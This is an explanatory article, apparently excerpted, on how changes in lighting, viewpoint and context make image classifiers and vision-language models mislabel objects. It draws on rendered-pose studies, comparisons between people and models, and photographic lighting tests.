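# How lighting, viewpoint and context mislead image classifiers, and how users find out

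## What an image classifier does and what can mislead it

A design student photographed a suitcase with a phone app that names objects. The app identified the suitcase correctly from the front but labeled it "forklift" from the side.

Wang and An (2021), who report the case in *Explainability via Interactivity?*, built the app for a university course. It runs an image classifier, a program that takes an image and gives a score to each label on a list. Such programs also help read medical scans and steer cars, and many are very accurate on photographs like the ones they learned from. The student's suitcase was the same in both pictures, but a classifier works only from the picture, and the two pictures had little in common.

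### From pixels to confidence

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains about 150,000 numbers. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers and ends with one score for each label. The multipliers come from training, in which a computer runs through photographs with known labels and adjusts the multipliers a little each time, so that the right label's score rises relative to the others. Every pixel can affect every score, including pixels outside the object, because a standard classifier has no separate step that cuts the object out.

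Scores can be any size, positive or negative. To make them readable, most classifiers pass them through a function called softmax, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. The outcome is the classifier's confidence in each label, a share of the total between 0 and 100%. Here is an invented classifier with only three labels, looking at a suitcase from two sides:

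| Label | Score, front | Confidence, front | Score, side | Confidence, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suitcase | 2.0 | 49.0% | 1.7 | 35.8% |
| forklift | 1.8 | 40.1% | 2.1 | 53.4% |
| backpack | 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.5 | 10.8% |

A shift of 0.3 in each score reversed the answer because the two scores were close to begin with. Had "suitcase" started at 8.0, the same shift would only have lowered its confidence from 99.7% to 99.6%. Scores can be this close for real pictures too. In the course that Wang and An describe, a classifier labeled a shoe as a sandal with 56.5% confidence and gave "running shoe" 31.2%. The gap between two scores can be calculated from the ratio of their confidences. Here it is about 0.6, so lowering the "sandal" score by 0.3 and raising the "running shoe" score by 0.3 would have been just enough to put "running shoe" first.

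Because confidence is a share, it depends on the other labels on the list. Removing "forklift" from the table raises the confidence for the front view of the suitcase from 49.0% to 81.8%, even though the image is the same. The list usually has no "none of these" option, so an object that is missing from it still gets some label.

A classifier's confidence can also differ from the chance that its label is right. Dividing every score in the table by 2 would keep the labels in the same order but lower the suitcase's confidence from 49.0% to 42.1%. Engineers use this adjustment, called temperature scaling, to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Many classifiers need calibrating. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a small older network had an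 average confidence close to its accuracy, while a more accurate network with 110 layers was substantially overconfident.

Calibration has improved since. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Those that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated, even on pictures from a new place or a different scanner. But a model that is well calibrated on familiar pictures may be less so on unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after temperature scaling had removed each model's general tendency to be over- or underconfident, calibration error rose for every model as the pictures became less like the training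 data.

### ImageNet and the main types of classifier

Much of the evidence about classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Researchers who write "ImageNet" usually mean the 1,000-label part used for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and had people check them, with one correct label per image. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the 2012 version has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images, which most published tests use, and 100,000 test images with secret labels.

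The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is the correct one. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The test photographs were ones people had chosen to put online, and they came from the same sources as the training images, so these results are weak evidence of how well a classifier would recognize a suitcase from an odd angle. Some of the labels are also unreliable. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, cite estimates that 15 to 21% of the validation images contain objects from several classes, so some answers counted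 as errors correctly name another object in the image.

The 2012 winner was a convolutional network, and so is MobileNet, the classifier in the suitcase app. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the transformer, a design from language processing, to images. It cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 pixels on a side, and treats them like the words of a sentence, so that information can pass between any two patches from the first layer on. The transformer has to learn from data which patches lie next to each other, while a convolutional network has this built in. Neither design has built-in knowledge of lighting or three-dimensional shape.

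OpenAI's CLIP replaced the fixed list of labels with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each label, such as "A photo of a suitcase", and passes the similarities through softmax. It reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its training images. Users can change the list of labels by typing, but the wording matters because "crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine, and ImageNet includes both.

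CLIP and the chat assistants that accept photographs are vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. The assistants answer in free wording, so a tester has to convert each answer into a label before scoring it. The test method greatly affects the score. On a sample of 625 ImageNet pictures, Kisel and colleagues measured 99.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it chose among the right label and three random wrong ones, and 74.7% when it chose among all 1,000 labels. On a larger set of 31,250 images, with the best method for each model, GPT-4o reached 76.4% and the open model Qwen3-VL 68.7%. SigLIP 2, a model of the CLIP type, reached 84.1%, and EVA-02, a transformer trained on the ImageNet labels, reached 90.1%. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 came from errors in ImageNet's labels, since correcting them raised GPT-4o to 82.4% and left EVA-02's score unchanged. The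 figures for chat assistants are already old, because the study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and did not include GPT-5.

### Lighting, viewpoint and context

The lighting, viewpoint and context in a photograph can change while the object stays the same. Lighting is the brightness, color and direction of the light on the scene. Viewpoint is the direction and distance from which the camera sees the object, and turning the object has a similar effect to moving the camera. Context is everything in the image except the object to be named, such as the background and nearby objects. Ordinary photographs vary in all three at once. In *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), annotators compared each ImageNet validation image with three typical pictures of its class. They marked pose as different in around 80% of the images, and background in a similar share.

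Light changes the numbers in the grid. A pixel's value depends on how much light reaches a surface, how much of it the surface reflects and how the camera is set, but the classifier receives only the resulting value. A white suitcase in shade and a gray one in sunlight can therefore give the same values. A warm lamp raises red relative to blue, and a lamp at the side casts shadows whose edges are not edges of the object. Dim light also adds grain because light arrives in discrete units, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. A pixel that collects an average of 10,000 units varies by about 1% from one shot to the next, while one that collects an average of 100 varies by about 10%.

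Changing the viewpoint rearranges the image more thoroughly than changing the lighting does. Some surfaces disappear from view, others appear, and the object's outline changes. A suitcase, for example, is a broad rectangle from the front and a narrow upright one from the side. Doubling the camera's distance from an object reduces the number of pixels it covers to about a quarter. A camera that moves around an object also records different reflections and a different part of the background, so lighting and context rarely stay the same when the viewpoint changes.

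Context can change a classifier's answer even when the object's own pixels stay the same, because the scores depend on the whole image. This often helps. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name the object in a marked box. People named 14% of the smallest objects when everything outside the box was removed, and 4.7 times as many when they saw the full scene. For the largest objects, they named 67% without the scene and only 1.1 times as many with it. A small gray lump beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, so a classifier that ignored the keyboard would lose useful evidence.

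The surrounding scene can mislead both people and models when it is unusual for the object. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), a normal scene raised people's accuracy by 4% over no scene, but people found small objects floating in the wrong surroundings harder to name than objects with no surroundings. Vision-language models follow a similar pattern. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that a fitting scene helped several models name an object, even when noise covered the object, and that a clashing scene distracted them. *ORIC* (2025) reports a small trial of four large models, with 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The models were nearly perfect when the right answer agreed with the scene, but did much worse on the same pictures when asked about an unexpected object that was there or an expected one that was missing.

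### Attacks, averages and worst cases

Errors caused by lighting, viewpoint or context differ from those caused by pixel-level adversarial attacks, which have had far more publicity. An attacker computes a small distortion of a clean image, tailored to confuse a classifier. The distortion may change each pixel by only a few steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and people often cannot see it. Switching off a lamp can visibly change most pixels by dozens of steps, and nobody has to design the change or know anything about the classifier. A defense against small, tailored distortions therefore may not help a classifier recognize a suitcase seen from the side.

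Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case from worst-case performance. An average-case test uses conditions drawn at random or as they occur, while a worst-case test searches for conditions that cause errors. Suppose a tester photographs each of 100 objects from 36 directions, one every 10 degrees, and the classifier misclassifies each object from exactly 3 of them. Its average-case accuracy is 33 out of 36, or 92%. On a worst-case test that passes an object only if the classifier is right from every direction, it scores 0%.

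Neither figure is the error rate that a user will see. If a classifier fails only on views from below, and one in a hundred of the user's photographs is taken from there, the user will see about 1% errors. Worst-case results also depend on how thoroughly researchers searched, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. Adversarial attacks are worst-case tests, but researchers can also search over lighting and camera positions, without tampering with pixels.

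### Why an error does not name its cause

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of what defines the object. In the standard example, most cows in the training photographs stand on pasture, so a classifier can identify cows by detecting grass. Training does not correct this because it reinforces the use of any cue that predicts the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes how a model that relies too heavily on a shortcut can be accurate on average but no better than guessing on images where the cue is absent or reversed.

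Test images that resemble the training images cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a misleading feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were in the other two corners, and the stars were larger. Shape, number of white pixels or position would each have been enough to tell them apart. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, as it would have using any of the three. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had used position.

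That test worked because the researchers knew which cue they had changed. Outside the laboratory, a changed answer usually has several possible causes. A classifier might label a cow correctly on pasture but wrongly on a beach. The missing grass may have lowered the score for "cow", and the sand and water may have raised the score for another label. Either change could cause the error. The beach is probably brighter too, and the cow may be farther away. A picture of the same cow in the same light on bare gray ground would help, since it removes the grass without adding sand or water. Collecting more failures is not enough by itself to identify the cause because, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out, a group of failing images may reflect one misleading cue, several different ones, or simply a lack of evidence for the right label. The suitcase's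 side view also changed several things at once. It hid the front panel, changed the outline and may have brought in another part of the room, and two photographs are too few to tell which of these led the classifier to answer "forklift".

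## Tests with rendered objects: changing the viewpoint

To learn whether the side view alone made the app answer "forklift", the student would have had to change the angle and nothing else. That is hard with a real suitcase but easy with a renderer, a program like the one inside a video game that computes a picture from a 3D model of an object, a virtual camera and virtual lights. A researcher can change one number, such as the object's angle, and keep the others fixed, so any change in the label must be due to that number.

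Rendering is also fast enough to show one object in a million poses, including some that would be expensive to photograph, such as a school bus on its roof. But a classifier may mislabel a rendered bus just because the picture looks artificial, so careful researchers first check that it recognizes the rendered object in an ordinary pose.

### Three million pictures of each object

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used the 30 best of about 100 3D models. Twenty were vehicles and ten were things a car might pass, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. The main classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network with a top-1 accuracy of 77% on ImageNet. It was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, from all around it and at three distances.

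Six numbers set the pose of an object. Three are angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, like a car on a turntable. Pitch tips it forward or backward, and roll tips it sideways. The other three numbers give its horizontal position, its vertical position and its distance from the camera.

For the search, a computer drew all six numbers at random, rendered the object in that pose, passed the picture to the classifier and recorded the label. The angles could take any value in the full circle, and the object's center had to stay inside the picture. The background was plain gray, so the classifier had no help from context. The researchers repeated this a million times for each object under each of three lighting settings.

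Inception-v3's median accuracy across the 30 objects was only 3.09%. The supplement to *Strike (with) a Pose* gives 0.3% for the jeep, 3.5% for the school bus and 49.9% for the umbrella. The wrong answers varied widely, and 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels turned up at least once. The model's confidence was typically 21% for wrong answers and 41% for right ones, but a typical object still received 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence.

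Other classifiers failed on the same pictures. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had mislabeled with at least 90% confidence, and tested them on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and the newer ResNet-50. AlexNet typically mislabeled 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also mislabeled 99.7% of ordinary random poses, which weakens the evidence for a shared flaw. YOLOv3, a program that finds and names objects in a scene, provided stronger evidence. It correctly named 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labeled correctly, but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had mislabeled.

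### What "97% of pose space" includes

The study's best-known claim is that classifiers mislabel 97% of an object's pose space, meaning all the combinations of the six numbers. Most of those combinations produce images unlike any photograph a person would take. When a computer picks pitch and roll at random from the full circle, with every angle equally likely, fewer than one object in a hundred ends up within 10 degrees of upright on both, and the rest are leaning, lying on their side or upside down.

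The distances are also extreme. In a second renderer, which the researchers set up to match the first, the object could be 2 to 30 units from the camera. The ordinary views, on which accuracy was 83%, were at 4, 6 and 8 units, and about one random pose in seven falls between 4 and 8. At 30 units an object covers a twenty-fifth of the area it does at 6, and at 2 units part of it may be outside the picture. Correct answers were concentrated at the closer distances. The ordinary views also had a white background and different lighting, so pose does not account for the entire drop from 83% to 3%.

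Distance and position cannot explain all the errors. The same random search produced error rates of only 4 to 5% on three soccer balls. A ball looks much the same from every side, which suggests that rotation caused most of the errors on the other objects. But a soccer ball's black and white pattern may also make it unusually easy to recognize. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, though many of those errors were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

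A further experiment changed one number at a time. The researchers took 100 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had labeled correctly, gave one of the six numbers 100 new random values, and noted how often the label became wrong and how small a change was enough. These are the medians:

| What changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
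| Yaw | 69% | 10.3 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2 degrees |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area in the picture |
| Left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The experiment shows that the classifier's correct answers occupy small, isolated regions of pose space, and that a small change in pose can move an object out of one. It does not show that tipping a bus by 8 degrees generally makes it unrecognizable, or give the error rate for an ordinary photograph taken from a slightly different angle. The starting poses came from the random search, so many were already odd, and the classifier may have barely gotten them right. The smallest change is also the most harmful of 100 tries.

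The failures also occur in real images. The researchers filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles, and found frames that Inception-v3 mislabeled with high confidence. They also collected 150 mislabeled photographs from the internet and rendered similar objects in the same poses. The classifier mislabeled 98.3% of the renderings based on photographs with unusual poses. It labeled about 45% of the renderings correctly when the original photograph looked ordinary, so something other than pose had probably caused the errors on those photographs. The researchers also released a tool that lets users rotate the objects themselves.

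### Why the lighting comparison says little

The three lighting settings were bright, medium and dark, all with white light from straight above. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues calculated the accuracy under each setting and took the largest difference between any two. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points, and they concluded that accuracy was low regardless of the lighting.

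That is correct, but it does not mean that light matters little. An accuracy of 3% can fall by at most 3 points, however harmful the dark is. In relative terms, 2.29 points is large, since going from 2% accuracy in the dark to 4.3% in bright light more than doubles it. The labels also changed with the light. The researchers listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under each of the three light settings, and for the typical object, only 47% of all the labels listed appeared on all three lists. Measuring the effect of light would require starting from ordinary poses, where accuracy is high enough for a large drop to show.

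### Training on the failures

If a classifier fails on upside-down buses because its training set had none, adding some should help. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. They added 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of the 30 objects to the ImageNet training set and retrained the network. On new random poses of the same objects, the typical error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects of the same kinds, such as a different school bus, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

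The network had mostly learned to recognize 30 particular 3D models. The supplement to *Strike (with) a Pose* points out that the experiment's design made this easy. The new pictures had their own labels, separate from the original 1,000, and all had the same gray background. The network could therefore use the gray as a shortcut to narrow its choice to 30 labels, and a color or texture might then be enough to pick the right one. The researchers suspected that many more 3D models would work better, but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed. Later training methods for viewpoint have had more objects to train on.

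### One factor at a time

Comparing viewpoint with other factors requires pictures that vary each one separately. *PUG* (2023), a family of image sets from Meta, includes PUG: ImageNet for this purpose. It contains 88,328 pictures of 724 three-dimensional models from 151 ImageNet classes, rendered with the video-game engine Unreal. Each picture changes one factor and leaves the others at their default values. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of three of the eleven networks tested: ResNet-50, the transformer Swin and a large version of CLIP.

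| What varied | ResNet-50 | Swin | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera yaw | 38.1% | 56.0% | 52.3% |
| Camera pitch | 33.1% | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| Camera roll | 26.9% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| Object yaw | 38.0% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Object pitch | 23.6% | 35.3% | 29.0% |
| Object roll | 22.9% | 34.2% | 26.4% |
| Size | 35.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Texture | 27.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| Background | 29.5% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
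| Light | 13.6% | 19.1% | 4.3% |
| *ImageNet photographs, for comparison* | 81.5% | 83.6% | 72.8% |

All eleven networks were less accurate when an object was tipped (pitch or roll) than when it was turned on the spot (yaw). Part of the difference comes from the choice of angles, because the six yaw angles include 0 degrees, where the object is unturned, while the object's pitch and roll angles start at 45. This doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if ResNet-50 had been right on every unturned picture, its accuracy on the other five yaw angles would have averaged about 26%, still above its results for pitch and roll. Yaw also caused fewer errors in the one-number-at-a-time experiment with Inception-v3. A likely reason is that people photograph cars and chairs from all sides but almost always the right way up, so training pictures cover yaw much better.

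The last row of the table, for light, cannot be ranked against the others, so it does not show that light is the most harmful factor. *PUG* varied size, texture and pose in a plain scene called "SaltFlats", but varied the light in a different scene, "Opera", which may itself have caused some of the errors. The light also changed in color rather than brightness, with settings such as pure red, green and blue. Without the accuracy for "Opera" under normal light, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss the colors caused.

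Similarly, the difference between 81.5% and 38.0% in the ImageNet row does not measure the effect of yaw. The photographs cover 1,000 classes instead of 151, and the 3D models varied a lot in quality, so some may be hard to recognize from any side. The scores can still be used to compare networks, and they show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy when yaw varies. One transformer was slightly more accurate than Swin on ImageNet (84.3%) but reached only 38.0% when the object's yaw varied, compared with Swin's 56.9%. Across the eleven networks, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under varied yaw.

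### Larger networks and larger training sets

Inception-v3 was trained on about 1.3 million pictures, and later networks on hundreds or thousands of times as many. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, measured how much the extra training data helped. They rotated 17 objects in 2-degree steps around three axes, rendered them against two fitting backgrounds and a gray one, and tested 38 networks on the images. They left out rotations that do not look unusual, such as turning a truck around its vertical axis, and used only objects that ResNet-50 named correctly more than 90% of the time when nearly upright.

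All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points, with an average loss of 29.5. The loss depended heavily on the amount of training data and little on the type of network. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network trained on 300 million images, lost the least. SWAG, a group of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, also did well but did not beat it, so the amount of data was not the only factor. The researchers point out that Noisy Student was also trained on artificially rotated and slanted pictures. CLIP was an exception among networks with a lot of training data, perhaps because it was not trained further on the ImageNet labels.

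Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by 90 degrees. At that angle, even the best network labeled a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine. For most networks, rotations in the plane of the picture, which leave the same surfaces visible, reduced accuracy slightly less than other rotations. Rotating the whole picture instead of only the object made the weaker networks less accurate but the best ones more accurate, which suggests that the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright scene had misled the best networks.

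Networks make more mistakes when several things change together. Abbas and Deny found that turning an object around all three axes lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it around one, and that also making the object smaller brought the total loss to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for each change alone predicted the combined accuracy. If a network is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of small ones, it will be right on about 56% of objects that are both. This helps to explain why Inception-v3's accuracy was as low as 3%. The random search changed three angles, the distance and the position at once, and each change lowered accuracy further.

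Real pictures were easier for the networks to classify than rendered ones. The researchers also used about 10,000 frames from videos in which people walked around everyday objects. Accuracy on these frames was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same ten kinds of object, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. Someone who walks around a chair mostly changes the yaw and never sees the chair upside down, so the 5.2-point drop is probably closer to what a user would experience than the results from rendered objects.

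*Objaverse* (2022), which presents a collection of 818,000 3D models, includes a test of CLIP with far more objects. The researchers rendered each object from 12 random orientations and had seven versions of CLIP choose among about 1,200 labels. Depending on the version, CLIP labeled 21 to 33% of individual pictures correctly, and it labeled 44 to 52% of objects correctly in at least one of their 12 pictures. The researchers interpreted the gap as the accuracy lost to unusual orientations.

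That reading is too simple, because 12 attempts give a better chance of success than one, whatever the cause of the errors. OpenAI's larger version of CLIP was right on 29.1% of pictures and recognized 52.3% of objects at least once. It therefore missed almost half of the objects from all 12 sides, and a bad angle is unlikely to be the only reason for that. For the objects it recognized at least once, it was right on about 56% of the views (29.1 out of 52.3). Viewpoint mattered a great deal for those objects, but it was not responsible for most of the 71% of pictures that the model got wrong.

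### Views that hide the object

No classifier could name every object from every angle. A painting seen edge-on looks like a thin line, and a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. Vision researchers call a view accidental when the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tried to separate accidental views from views that are merely unusual. A network like CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before comparing it with any label. The researchers measured how much the features changed when the camera moved slightly, and called a view unstable if the change was large. They then automatically divided the unstable views into two groups, which roughly matched accidental and unusual views. On frames from videos of real objects, CLIP's first choice of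 label was right for 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of unusual ones and 48.4% of accidental ones. On rendered household goods, the right label was among CLIP's top five for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unusual ones and 3.0% of accidental ones.

For CLIP, the grouping agreed with a person's judgment of which views were accidental only 69% of the time. Still, the results show that a score averaged over all directions mixes errors that a better classifier could avoid with errors that no classifier could. One way to tell the two kinds of error apart is to show the same pictures to people.

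### People and models on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 observers with 147 rendered pictures of 51 objects without backgrounds. For each picture, observers chose between a correct and an incorrect name, so guessing would give 50%. One part of the test had no time limit. In the other, the picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering checkerboard that interrupts further processing in the brain.

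Five image classifiers with fixed label lists took the same test, as did seven vision-language models. These are the main results:

| Who or what | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five fixed-label classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
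| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People with enough time lost nothing when the objects turned, so nearly all the pictures contained enough information to choose the right name. The classifiers lost about 30 points, and a program could match their 67% by being right on a third of the pictures and guessing on the rest. When the researchers turned the objects by only 10 degrees from their usual pose, though, the five classifiers scored between 91% and 100%. The 8-degree figure for Inception-v3 came from poses that were often already strange, so it doesn't show that classifiers usually fail when an object turns slightly from its usual pose.

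Without a time limit, people took about two seconds to answer. With only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to about the level of the classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people need extra processing to recognize a turned object, perhaps several rounds of it, whereas a standard classifier does the same amount of calculation for every picture. Even when their accuracy was similar, the classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and people on different ones. For example, all five classifiers labeled a stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognized its overall shape even in 40 milliseconds.

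The way the researchers chose the pictures made the test harder for classifiers than for people. They selected the pictures using another classifier, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had mislabeled 45 of the 96 rotated pictures. For those 45, the alternative to the correct name was EfficientNet's wrong label, and classifiers tend to share errors. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on these pictures and 80.0% on the 51 that EfficientNet had labeled correctly. The researchers estimate that EfficientNet fails on roughly 14.5% of random poses. If the chosen pictures are typical, the five classifiers would score about 76% on a random sample, not 67%. This would narrow the gap between classifiers and people but not close it. On the 51 pictures that EfficientNet labeled correctly, people were nearly 100% correct, while SWAG, again the best classifier, scored 82%.

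Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about a percentage point of human accuracy. One possible reason is that a chat assistant, like a person, has both names while it processes the picture, so it can check each name against the picture. Another is that the 3D models were freely available online, so pictures of them may have been in Gemini's training data. Ollikka and colleagues could not decide between these explanations. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy on the harder pictures from 95% to 91%.

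### Naming an object and judging its rotation

All of these models are now old, but the results for fixed-label classifiers still matter for apps like the one with the suitcase, which run small networks of that kind. The scores are little guide to how any particular chat assistant performs in 2026, because one model from 2024 already matched people on this small test while another did worse than guessing.

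Several recent tests concern rotation, but most of them measure whether a model can tell how far an object has turned, not whether it can still name the object. A model has to ignore the angle to name a turned chair, so it can do that well and still be bad at measuring the angle.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested the second ability in 12 vision-language models, using pairs of pictures of household objects that had turned about their vertical axis. None of the tasks required naming the object. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could tell whether an object had turned 97.9% of the time, but it classed the turn correctly as small, medium or large only 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. When three open models were asked for the exact angle, at least 91.8% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. They gave much the same answers without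 any pictures, which suggests that they were mostly repeating common numbers.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests something closer to recognition. It used pictures containing text that can change its meaning when the picture is turned upside down. Many models could read the text in both the original and the rotated picture, but their accuracy was close to zero when they saw only the original and had to predict what the text would say after the rotation.

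*4MT-VLM* (2026) moved the viewpoint around a scene and asked models to pick out the scene they had seen before, a task where guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna identified every scene from the original viewpoint. From a new viewpoint, its accuracy ranged from 15% to 75% across test settings, and none of 14 open models scored above 31%. The test measures memory for places, so a model could fail it and still name every object in the scene.

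*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features for other programs to use. The encoders had to mark which part of a picture belonged to an object, after seeing the object marked in other views. Accuracy generally fell as the new view moved further from the earlier ones. It dropped a lot for SigLIP 2 at extreme viewpoints, and less for CLIP and the newer DINOv3. So the features in recent encoders still depend on viewpoint. But marking an object's outline is a finer task than naming it, and a model may still name an object correctly from viewpoints where it can no longer outline it accurately.

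## Tests with lamps and cameras: changing the light

Researchers can set the light directly in a renderer, but when they take photographs, the camera may adjust its own settings as the room gets brighter or darker. Dimming a lamp may therefore barely change the picture, and errors in a lighting test may come from the camera instead of the lamp.

### From the lamp to the picture

The light that reaches a surface depends on the lamp's power, distance and direction. Moving a small lamp twice as far away cuts the light to a quarter. A surface turned 60 degrees away from the lamp receives half as much light as one that faces it. This is why the sides of a suitcase differ in brightness, and why moving the lamp changes which side is darker. A shiny surface also reflects some light like a mirror, and if that light reaches the camera, the picture shows a white patch of glare where the color and pattern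 should be.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe three camera settings that determine how bright the picture is. The exposure time is how long the sensor collects light. A longer time makes the picture brighter but blurs anything that moves. The aperture is the opening in the lens. Photographers give its size as an f-number, the lens's focal length divided by the width of the opening, so f/5 is a wide opening and f/16 a narrow one. A wide opening lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. The gain, or ISO, amplifies the sensor's signal. It adds no light, so it makes the grain more visible along with the object. Together, until a pixel reaches its maximum:

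brightness ∝ light from the surface × exposure time × gain ÷ (f-number)²

A camera on automatic exposure measures the brightness across the frame and chooses settings that should keep the picture from being too dark or too bright. If someone dims a lamp to a quarter of its power, the camera can compensate by collecting light for 1/15 of a second instead of 1/60. A handheld phone would then take a blurrier picture rather than a darker one. The camera's software also reduces grain, scales red, green and blue to cancel the color of the lamp, and compresses the file. The camera therefore removes much of the change in brightness and color before the picture reaches the classifier. Shadows and glare mostly remain, because no single exposure setting suits both the bright and dark sides of an object.

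### Why darkening a photograph in software is different

Editing finished photographs is much easier than taking new ones in different light, but the results differ because dim light makes real photographs grainier. A pixel that varies by about 1% from one shot to the next in a bright room would vary by 4% with a sixteenth of the light. Darkening the bright photograph in software reduces its brightness and grain by the same proportion, so the variation stays near 1%.

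Software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. If a white label on a box was so bright that all its pixels reached the maximum value of 255, the writing on it is lost. Darkening the file turns the label into a blank gray patch, whereas a shorter exposure would have recorded the writing. Likewise, brightening a dark photograph cannot recover detail lost in the grain. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, conclude that some errors have to be prevented when the camera takes the picture.

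This limits what one of the largest tests with real objects can show about light. For *CURE-OR*, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) photographed 100 objects, such as toys and office supplies, with five cameras, from five sides and against five backgrounds, for a total of 12,500 photographs. Software then produced 80 versions of each, a million images in all, including some that were blurred, speckled or overlaid with dirt. The researchers also used software, rather than changes to the lamps, to make the versions that were too dark or too bright.

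The researchers sent 230,000 of the images to each of two commercial services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision, and counted an answer as correct if a right label was among the five highest-confidence labels. They tested each service on 23 objects it had recognized relatively well in the unedited photographs. Blur, speckles and one kind of dirt reduced accuracy the most, to below 1% for Amazon and about 0.1% for Microsoft. These figures are not typical of a user's photographs, because the researchers had set the strongest level of each edit at about the point where people could hardly recognize the objects.

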